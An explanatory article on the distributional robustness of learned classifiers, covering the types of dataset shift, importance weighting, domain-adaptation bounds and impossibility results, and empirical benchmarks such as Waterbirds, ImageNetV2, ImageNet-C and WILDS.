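# Distributional Robustness of Learned Classifiers

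## What a classifier learns from, and what can change afterwards

Distributional robustness is the ability of a classifier to stay accurate on data that differ from its training data. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the program's rule until its answers match the labels. The rule and its accuracy therefore depend on those examples. A spam filter that worked well on the mail of a few years ago may do badly today, because spammers have changed what they write.

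### Training and testing

Here x denotes an input and y its label, the correct class. A feature is any property of x that a rule could use. In a photograph of a bird, the shape of the beak and the colour of the pixels behind the bird are both features. In older systems, engineers chose and measured the features. A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It derives its own features from the raw pixels, and its developers do not necessarily know which ones it uses.

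Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, and that measure is the loss. The usual choice for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 for the right answer costs a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

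θ̂ = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

A classifier's risk is its expected loss over everything the data source could produce. Developers have only a sample from that source, so they minimise the average loss on the sample (the empirical risk). This method is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It doesn't distinguish between features, so the classifier can learn to use any property of the input that lowers the average.

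A low training loss is weak evidence that a classifier will work on new examples, since a large network can memorise its training examples. Developers therefore set aside a held-out test set before training and measure accuracy on it. If the test examples are drawn at random from the same source as the training examples, the score is a sound estimate of accuracy on that source. For example, if the classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test examples right, its estimated accuracy is 95%, plus or minus about 1.5 percentage points.

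The estimate applies only to that source. A larger test set from the same source narrows the margin of error but provides no evidence about a different one. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used donations from university students as its healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two sets of samples almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. It would have scored just as well on held-out samples from the same sets, but neither score would have been good evidence of how well it could diagnose a new patient.

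### Four ways the data can change

The joint distribution P(x,y) describes how often each input occurs together with each label. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x,y), can be factored as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y). In the first, P(x) is the distribution of inputs and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given an input. In the second, P(y) is how common each class is and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within a class. Distribution shift means that P(x,y) differs between training and later use. In each standard type of shift, one factor changes and the other stays fixed.

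Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (or covariates), P(x), changes but P(y|x) does not. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer within five years from a person's recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk for someone with given habits. Storkey stresses that a model with P(y|x) exactly right would need no correction. An approximate model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, can become less accurate because it fits best where training examples were plentiful, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

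Under label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August on X-rays from patients of whom 0.1% had the disease. During an outbreak in January, pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but far more patients have it, so a patient with a given X-ray is more likely to have it too. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 1% of those without. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a patient with the shadow has about an 8% chance of pneumonia; at 5%, the chance is about 83%. A classifier that still assumes the August rate will miss cases when the image is ambiguous.

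Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the same input now has a different right answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of names for soft drinks. A customer who asks for a "coke" wants a cola in one part of the United States and may want any fizzy drink in another. Concept shift may be undetectable from the inputs alone. If everyone agreed tomorrow to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", photographs of the animals would not change, so no number of unlabelled photographs would reveal the shift.

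Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training data as a mixture of groups g, each with its own distribution P_g, and the later data as a mixture of the same groups with other weights:

P_train = Σ_g α_g P_g,  P_later = Σ_g β_g P_g

A survey in a railway station will reach many leisure travellers but few commuters, because commuters are in a hurry. If a classifier is trained on the answers and then applied to all passengers, the proportions of the two groups change, which is an example of subpopulation shift. Yang and colleagues distinguish several basic kinds. A class or an attribute may be rare in training and common later, or an attribute may be missing from training altogether. In a spurious correlation, an attribute is associated with a label in training but not afterwards.

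These categories overlap (label shift is subpopulation shift in which the groups are the classes), and researchers have used the names inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected existing definitions and found that some papers required P(y|x) to stay fixed under covariate shift, while another required it to change. They proposed definitions close to the ones above. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still sorts shifts into covariate, label and concept shift.

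Real changes rarely fit one pure type. A new hospital can bring a different scanner, mix of patients and habits of diagnosis all at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change together, which they considered uncommon and, at the time, impossible to solve. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses such cases, where covariate and label shift combine, and notes criticism that either assumption alone is too narrow for common tasks. The pure types are most useful as assumptions that a developer can state and then try to check.

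### From selection bias to dataset shift

Statisticians and economists studied this problem first, calling it sample selection bias. A lender knows who repaid only among the applicants it approved, so a repayment model built on those records describes a selected group. In the 1970s the economist James Heckman proposed a correction with two equations, one for the outcome and one for whether a person enters the sample, that allows the errors of the two equations to be correlated.

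How examples are selected determines which shift results. If inclusion is random, there is no shift. Inclusion that depends only on x can produce covariate shift, and inclusion that depends only on y can produce label shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that if inclusion depends on both, any of the types can appear, alone or together.

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000, along with a correction that gives more weight to training examples of the kind that will be common later. The book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues grew out of a 2006 workshop on the subject at NIPS, a machine learning conference. The book established "dataset shift" as the general term, though "distribution shift" is now used more often.

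### Environments, core features and spurious features

An environment is a setting that produces data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera location or a year. Moving a classifier from one environment to another can cause any of the shifts above. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which cows stand on grass in one environment and in a desert in another, while the animal itself stays the same.

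A core feature is a property whose link to the label holds in every environment the classifier is meant for. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Both definitions depend on the intended use, so grass may be a good clue for a camera that will always film the same pasture.

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as water birds, and all other birds count as land birds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training images, 95% of water birds appear on water and 95% of land birds on land. In the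 test images, each kind of bird is split equally between the two backgrounds. Because the backgrounds are pasted in, the experimenter can set exactly how often each one appears with each label, which isn't possible with a collection of natural photographs.

To simplify, suppose there are equal numbers of each kind of bird and only two rules to choose from. The first uses the background and labels the image "water bird" whenever there is water in it. The second uses the bird and is right 90% of the time on any background, with errors because some birds are small, blurred or half-hidden.

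| Test images | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as training (95% on the usual background) | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced backgrounds | 50% | 90% |
| Reversed (5% on the usual background) | 5% | 90% |

ERM selects the background rule because it has the lower training loss. If each rule assigns the correct probability to its answers, the average loss is 0.20 for the background rule and 0.33 for the bird rule. The background rule is also more accurate on a held-out test set with the same mix of examples as the training set, at 95% compared with 90% for the bird rule.

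A classifier that combines the two clues and weighs them correctly for the training data still follows the background whenever they conflict, because the background supports its answer at odds of 19 to 1 and the bird supports the other at 9 to 1. Relying on a spurious feature can therefore be the right policy for the data at hand, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a version of this for linear models. Real networks also favour some features for reasons other than predictive accuracy, such as being easier to learn.

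The name of the shift depends on what x includes. If x is the whole image, P(y|x) is the same in all three rows of the table because the bird determines the label, so this is covariate shift. If x is only the background, P(y|x) changes, since the chance that a bird on water is a water bird falls from 95% to 5%. A classifier that relies on the background therefore faces concept shift, even though the definitions of the labels have not changed.

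### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy on the training mix doesn't show the difference between the two rules, so researchers also report accuracy by group. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of label and background. The background rule is right on every water bird on water and every land bird on land, and wrong on every bird in the other two groups. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the bird rule, provided the bird rule makes mistakes at the same rate in every group.

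Worst-group accuracy is useful because it is a lower bound on overall accuracy when only the proportions of the groups change. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average of the same group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them.

The groups in the actual dataset are very unequal. Of 4,795 training images, 3,498 show land birds on land and only 56 show water birds on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these images by ERM and measured 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in the worst group, so the network had learned something about birds as well as backgrounds. They weighted the average by each group's share of the training data because the test set is balanced. Waterbirds is still in use. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests its method on the dataset with and without the two rare groups in the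 training data.

Two features of the set-up make it easier than most practical problems. Sagawa and colleagues also balanced the backgrounds in the validation set, the separate images that developers use to compare training settings. They acknowledge that a validation set with the usual skew would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. They also knew the groups in advance. Worst-group accuracy covers only labelled groups, so a classifier can fail on an unlabelled one without affecting this figure.

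## What theory can and cannot guarantee on new data

Worst-group accuracy gives a guarantee against one kind of change, a new mix of groups that developers have already identified. Theorists have looked for guarantees that cover more kinds of change. They call the environment that supplied the training data the source, and the environment where the classifier will be used the target. The problem they study most is domain adaptation, in which developers have labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled inputs from the target. For example, a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier often has thousands of its own images but nobody free to label them.

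### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, developers can estimate target error from source examples by giving each example a weight:

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

Shimodaira introduced this correction, usually called importance weighting, in 2000. An input that is five times as common in the target as in the source counts five times.

Suppose a classifier that detects pedestrians is trained mostly on daytime photographs, but the target data has equal numbers of day and night photographs.

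| | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 50% | 0.556 | 5% |
| Night | 10% | 50% | 5 | 25% |

The source error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. The target error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%. Weighting the source errors by w(x) gives 0.9 × 0.556 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 25%, which is also 15%. This equality holds in general because P_source(x) × w(x) = P_target(x), so the weighted average loss over the source equals the ordinary average loss over the target.

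The calculation assumes that the error rate on night photographs is the same in the source and the target. If the source's night photographs came from a lit city centre and the target's come from country roads, the 25% may not hold for the target.

It also needs some night photographs in the source, because without them the weight for night would require dividing by zero. If every source photograph shows a daytime scene, each has a weight of 0.5 and the weighted error is 2.5%. That figure leaves out errors on night photographs, so the true target error could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, note that such gaps in coverage are typical of the high-dimensional inputs, such as images, that modern classifiers use.

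Inputs that are present in the source but rare can still make the estimate of target error unreliable. Suppose night photographs make up 1% of the source and half of the target, so each has a weight of 50. A sample of 1,000 source photographs will contain about ten night scenes, and each mistake on one adds five percentage points to the estimated target error. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), showed that the weights always average 1 and that their variance is E[w²] − 1, so a few very large weights make the variance large. A common rule of thumb divides the sample size by E[w²] to get an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give roughly the same precision. For 1,000 photographs, it is about 360 when 10% show night scenes and about 40 when 1% do. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under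 Covariate Shift* (2026) formally links E[w²], the variance of the weighted loss and the effective sample size.

Cortes and colleagues also used importance weights to train classifiers on simulated data, drawing the source and target points from bell curves of different widths. When the source curves were 0.75 times as wide as the target curves, learning succeeded. At 0.3 times the width, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points, because a few points far from the centre had very large weights and largely determined which classifier was chosen.

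That simulation used the exact weights, but nobody knows P(x) for real photographs, so the ratio has to be estimated. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) treats this estimation as a core difficulty of the approach.

The weights can also lose their effect when developers use them to train large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either class. The weights changed the results early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect on how many images the network labelled "dog". The likely reason is that weights matter when reducing a model's errors on some training examples increases its errors on others, and a network that fits every example avoids this trade-off. A penalty on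 large parameters restored part of the effect. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect faded. These results concern only training, and weights can still correct an estimate of a finished classifier's error.

### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did not assume that P(y|x) stays fixed. They proved an upper limit on target error instead of estimating it. Let H be the class of classifiers that training can choose from, for example all those with a straight-line boundary. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, every classifier h in H satisfies

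ε_target(h) ≤ ε_source(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

The source error ε_source(h) is the easy term, since developers have source labels.

The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, measures how much source and target inputs differ in ways that matter to classifiers in H. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so researchers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs, although computing it exactly is intractable for many choices of H. In practice, they approximate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate this classifier is, the larger the estimated divergence.

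The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H has low error on both the source and the target.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. If h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement rate on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

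The two Waterbirds rules illustrate how informative the bound can be. Let H contain only the background rule and the bird rule, and let the target be the test set with reversed backgrounds. The rules disagree on 14% of source images and 86% of target images, so the divergence term is 72 percentage points. The bird rule has the lowest combined error on source and target, at 10% on each, so λ is 20%.

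| | Source error | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 5% | 97% | 95% |
| Bird rule | 10% | 102% | 10% |

The bound is nearly exact for the background rule and useless for the bird rule. The divergence and λ are the same for every classifier in the class, so the classifier with the lowest bound is the one with the lowest source error, which here is the background rule.

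Developers also can't calculate λ without target labels. In the earlier example where everyone swaps the words "cat" and "dog", the divergence is zero, but every classifier's source and target errors sum to 100%, so λ is 1. The unlabelled photographs would look the same if λ were zero.

Later work has not removed λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) compares several bounds and finds that they contain similar quantities under other names. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved a sharper bound for a classifier trained with a different objective. The bound has no source-error term, only a divergence, λ and a small allowance.

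### The impossibility theorems

A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed. Developers more often assume covariate shift, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that it cannot replace either of these assumptions. When only one of the two holds alongside covariate shift, then for any algorithm and any sample sizes, they could construct a task on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of doing no better than a coin toss.

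Without the assumption that λ is small, a small divergence and covariate shift do not guarantee low error on the target. Suppose all the labelled data come from the odd-numbered houses on a long street, every label is 0, and the target is the even-numbered houses. H contains the classifiers that give one label up to some point along the street and the other label beyond it. The divergence is tiny because odd and even houses alternate, and covariate shift holds because each house has a single label that never changes. But the even-numbered houses could all be 0 or all be 1, and the data would look the same. Whatever labels an algorithm assigns to them, its error rates in the two cases sum to 100%, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time, however much data it has from the odd-numbered houses.

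Photographs raise the same difficulty, because an identical image almost never appears in both source and target. Assuming that identical images have identical labels therefore barely constrains the labels of new images. The pedestrian example avoided this problem by sorting photographs into two kinds, both present in the source, and assuming a constant error rate within each. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled examples from the target, which are easier to obtain.

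Now keep λ small and let the divergence be large. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Source labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. The target contains only inputs above 0.9. A classifier in H predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.7, which gives the lowest source error, 10%, and means predicting 0 for the whole target. Importance weighting counts only the source examples above 0.9, where the labels are 1, and so moves the threshold to 1. Which of the two is better depends on target labels that nobody has:

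| Target error | If target labels are 1 | If target labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 0% |
| Importance weighting | 0% | 100% |

λ is 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and the source data and unlabelled target inputs are identical. Weighting rescues the classifier in one case and ruins it in the other. The second case breaks covariate shift, because inputs above 0.9 have different labels in source and target. For the theorem itself, the paper restores covariate shift by alternating source and target inputs within that interval, like the odd and even houses.

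Stavropoulos describes the same danger for methods that reweight the source to reduce the divergence. The new weights can increase λ by any amount, and developers cannot observe the increase.

### When representations match but labels do not

The bound suggests another strategy when the source and target inputs differ too much. Many methods train a network to convert the inputs into a representation, a new set of features, whose distribution is the same in source and target. They then train a classifier on that representation using the source labels. Together, these steps make the first two terms of the bound small.

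Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case where learning an invariant representation fails completely. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ is right everywhere, so λ, the lowest combined source and target error that a single classifier can achieve, starts at zero.

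A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match perfectly. But the label is now 1 for values above ½ in the source and for values below ½ in the target. At every point, any classifier that uses this representation is wrong in exactly one of the two environments, so a classifier with zero source error has a target error of 100%. Matching the distributions has raised λ from 0 to 1.

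Replacing each target input x with 2 − x would have worked instead. This representation also spreads the target evenly between 0 and 1, and its labels agree with the source. The two representations match the inputs equally well and have the same source error, so telling which is right requires target labels. Johansson and colleagues give a similar example with two features, each of which predicts the source labels perfectly and has the same distribution in source and target. A classifier built on one feature has no target error, but a classifier built on the other misclassifies every target input.

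Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower limit on error for cases where the class proportions differ. Suppose half the source examples are positive and 90% of the target examples are. If the representations match exactly, a classifier labels the same share of examples positive in both environments. If that share is 50%, it is wrong on at least 40% of the target. At 90% it is wrong on at least 40% of the source, and anything in between splits the 40 points. Their theorem also covers imperfect matches:

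ε_source + ε_target ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the class proportions in source and target, and d_Z is the distance between the distributions of the representation. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 to 1, and the theorem applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. The bound is loose. When the representation distributions match perfectly and the class proportions are those above, it gives a minimum summed error of only about 7%. In the −1 to 2 example, half of each set is positive, so the bound is zero, although the summed error is 100%. Matching can therefore fail even when the class proportions are equal.

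In an experiment on three digit-image datasets, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to match source and target representations while learning the source labels. Target accuracy rose within ten iterations, then slowly fell while source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits the theorem because the datasets have different class proportions, but they also differ in many other ways.

### Algorithms that can decline to answer

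An algorithm can give a firmer guarantee if it is allowed to reject target data. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) proposed algorithms that compare summary statistics of the target inputs with those of the training inputs. If the statistics differ too much, the algorithm rejects the target data. Otherwise it returns a classifier whose target error is at most a constant times λ, plus a small allowance. The guarantee requires no assumption about the target inputs, and the algorithm must accept, with high probability, when the two input distributions are the same.

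Refusal protects against changes in the inputs but not in the labels. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped in the new data, the photographs still match the training photographs and the algorithm has to accept them, but λ is 1, so the guarantee allows any error rate. Klivans and colleagues proved that no algorithm of this kind can avoid the dependence on λ. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to some neural networks, and its guarantee still includes λ.

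The efficient algorithms of 2023 also assume that the training inputs have a convenient mathematical form, such as a bell curve in every direction. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that efficient algorithms need some such assumption, even for simple classes of classifier. They also proved that, without assumptions about the training inputs, rejecting individual examples is computationally no harder than rejecting the whole target set.

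### What has to stay fixed

The impossibility theorems apply only when there are no target labels, and even a few labels help. With a random sample of 100 labelled target photographs, developers could estimate the pedestrian classifier's error at 15%, plus or minus about 7 points, without assuming anything about how the target differs from the source. They can also train on such labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analysed training that minimises a weighted mix of source and target error, for example when a new user of a spam filter has marked a few messages by hand.

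Without target labels, every method has to assume that something stays the same. Importance weighting assumes that P(y|x) stays the same and that the source covers the target. Corrections for label shift assume that P(x|y) stays the same. Training methods that look for stable features, and methods that estimate accuracy without labels, make their own assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the most common mistake as naming a type of shift without checking whether the part assumed to be stable plausibly is. That check requires knowing how the data arise. In the pneumonia outbreak, for example, a correction for label shift alone would not be justified if the hospital replaced its scanner in the same month.

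## How much accuracy falls on new data

Researchers can measure the drop in accuracy by testing a classifier on held-out data from its training distribution and on labelled data from a new environment, then subtracting the second accuracy from the first. The size of the drop depends heavily on how they obtained the new data. Accuracy can fall by more than ten percentage points even on a new test set carefully built to match the original.

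### Repeating the original collection

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, was for years the standard test for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for it by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period. Paid online workers then did the original task of picking out the images of a given class from a grid of 48. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it is called its selection frequency. For each class, the researchers drew ten images with selection frequencies like those of the original test images and removed labelling errors by hand. The resulting 10,000 images are called ImageNetV2.

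Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points. The best model of the time dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance cannot explain this, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Another suspect was overuse of the old test set. Researchers had been tuning models on the same images for years, so the models might have come to fit those images in particular. In that case the newest models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less, because each extra point on the old test set was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. (Overuse that cost every model the same amount would escape this check.)

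Recht and colleagues concluded that the two test sets probably have different distributions, despite their efforts to match them. To see how much the choice of images matters, they built two more test sets from the same pool, using images that more workers had selected.

| How the new images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
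| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, yet the results differ by 14 points. The matched set may also be harder than its average frequency suggests. About ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. The new candidates came from an unfiltered pool, so a new image's score of 0.7 is more likely to be too high by chance than the same score for an original image. Part of the 11.8 points may therefore come from errors in the matching.

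### Damaging existing images

Researchers can avoid the problem of matching new test images to old ones by altering the old ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, is meant for networks that have not trained on these corruptions.

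Some corruptions hide an object more than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet. If E(s,c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c)

The overall score is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7, which means it made about 77% as many mistakes as AlexNet. On undamaged photographs it made only 55% as many, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its advantage was almost as large when the brightness changed, with a score of 57, but much smaller under a blur like frosted glass, with a score of 89. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much the corruptions raised each network's error rate above its rate on undamaged photographs, and by that measure they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

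Those scores are from 2019 and are for networks of the mid-2010s. Good results on artificially corrupted images are also a poor guide to other shifts, since a model can have them and still lose accuracy on a different dataset.

### Other places, times and people

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose shifts arise in real applications. In some of them, the test environments are absent from training. A classifier of animal species has to work on photographs from new camera traps (automatic cameras left in the wild), and a tumour detector has to work on tissue slides from a new hospital. Other datasets involve subpopulation shift, and the score is the accuracy in the worst environment. For example, a classifier that identified land use in satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa.

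Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS on which ordinary training suffered a large drop in accuracy, so the benchmark does not measure how often natural shifts cause such drops. They left out datasets where accuracy barely changed, including ones for recognizing objects from self-driving cars in different locations and for classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews by different users.

A difference between two environments may also have little to do with training. If land use is harder to recognise in African satellite images, even a classifier trained on those images would make many mistakes. One way to allow for this is to compare the classifier with the best one available for the target:

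relative regret = (target error of the source-trained classifier / lowest possible target error) − 1

The lowest possible error is the lowest that any classifier in the same class could achieve on the target. Suppose a classifier's error rate rises from 20% in the source to 30% in the target. If no classifier in the class could do better than 30% there, the regret is zero and the target is harder. If the best one would reach 20%, the regret is 50% of the lowest possible error, and training on the source has produced a rule that suits the target badly.

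High regret is a particular concern with tabular data, where each example is a row of recorded facts such as age, schooling and occupation. When the source is one US state and the target is another, P(y|x) often changes along with P(x). Two people in different states with identical rows can have different chances of a high income because wages differ between the states and the table has no column for local wages. More rows from the source state would not correct this, but labelled rows from the target state could. Several popular tabular benchmarks instead use different demographic groups as the source and target. Regret is small in those benchmarks, so they are a weak test of how a classifier responds to concept shift.

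### Accuracy on the line

Losses vary widely from one test set to another, but the ranking of the models usually changes little. Recht and colleagues also re-collected a test set for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes. Three of their models show the pattern:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
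| An older network (VGG) | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Random features, a simpler method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% have probits of 0, 1 and 2. The scale stretches the range near 100%, where each further percentage point requires removing a larger share of the remaining errors. The weakest model lost more than four times as many percentage points as the best, but the three models' losses are almost equal in probits.

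Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated how widely this pattern holds. Their experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression to modern neural networks. For each shift, they trained many models on the same distribution and measured every model's accuracy on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets. They then plotted one accuracy against the other in probits. On many shifts, the models lay close to a straight line:

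Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) ≈ u × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + v

The slope u and the offset v are the same for every model but differ between shifts. R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Re-collected test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
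| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line relating accuracy on the original test data to accuracy on new data, but not off it. The bounds of Ben-David and colleagues would allow far more scatter around that line.

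Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model in which such a line would appear. Give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the area of the bell curve to the left of a point. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

The probit of a classifier's accuracy is a linear function of its skill on any such test set, so plotting classifiers' probits on one test set against those on another also gives a straight line. If the new images are harder by a constant amount and their difficulty varies equally, the slope is 1 and every classifier loses the same number of probits, much as in the CIFAR-10 results. Recht and colleagues offered this model as an illustration rather than as the true explanation. It assumes that the same images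 are hard for all classifiers, which would be false if mainly the better classifiers got some images wrong.

The linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on new data has exceptions. On the tissue slides in WILDS, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the scatter. Miller and colleagues also found no regular trend when they added a common type of random noise to CIFAR-10 images.

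More recent comparisons follow the general pattern. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, compared a standard image network with a variant designed to handle rotated images. When they trained both from scratch, the variant led by 15.2, 1.8 and 2.7 points on datasets of pets, tissue and scenes, and by 15.3, 2.3 and 1.5 points on related datasets from other sources. The more accurate design stayed ahead on the new data, but two designs are too few to establish a linear relationship between accuracy on the original and new data.

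*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that task performance explained 92.4% of the variance in language models' robustness. Robustness here means answering consistently, which is different from being accurate on shifted data. A model that is almost always right must also be fairly consistent, so some of this relationship follows from the definitions.

### Effective robustness

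Because of the line, a high out-of-distribution accuracy may reflect nothing more than a high in-distribution accuracy. Effective robustness corrects for this by subtracting the accuracy that the line predicts. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted a line in ordinary percentages:

predicted new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 80% on the original test set is predicted to score 68.6% on the new one. If it actually scores 75%, its effective robustness is 6.4 points. A model that scores 85% on the original test set is predicted to score about 74.2% on the new one, so if it also scores 75%, its effective robustness is less than one point. The two models are equally accurate on the new images, but only the first is much more accurate than predicted.

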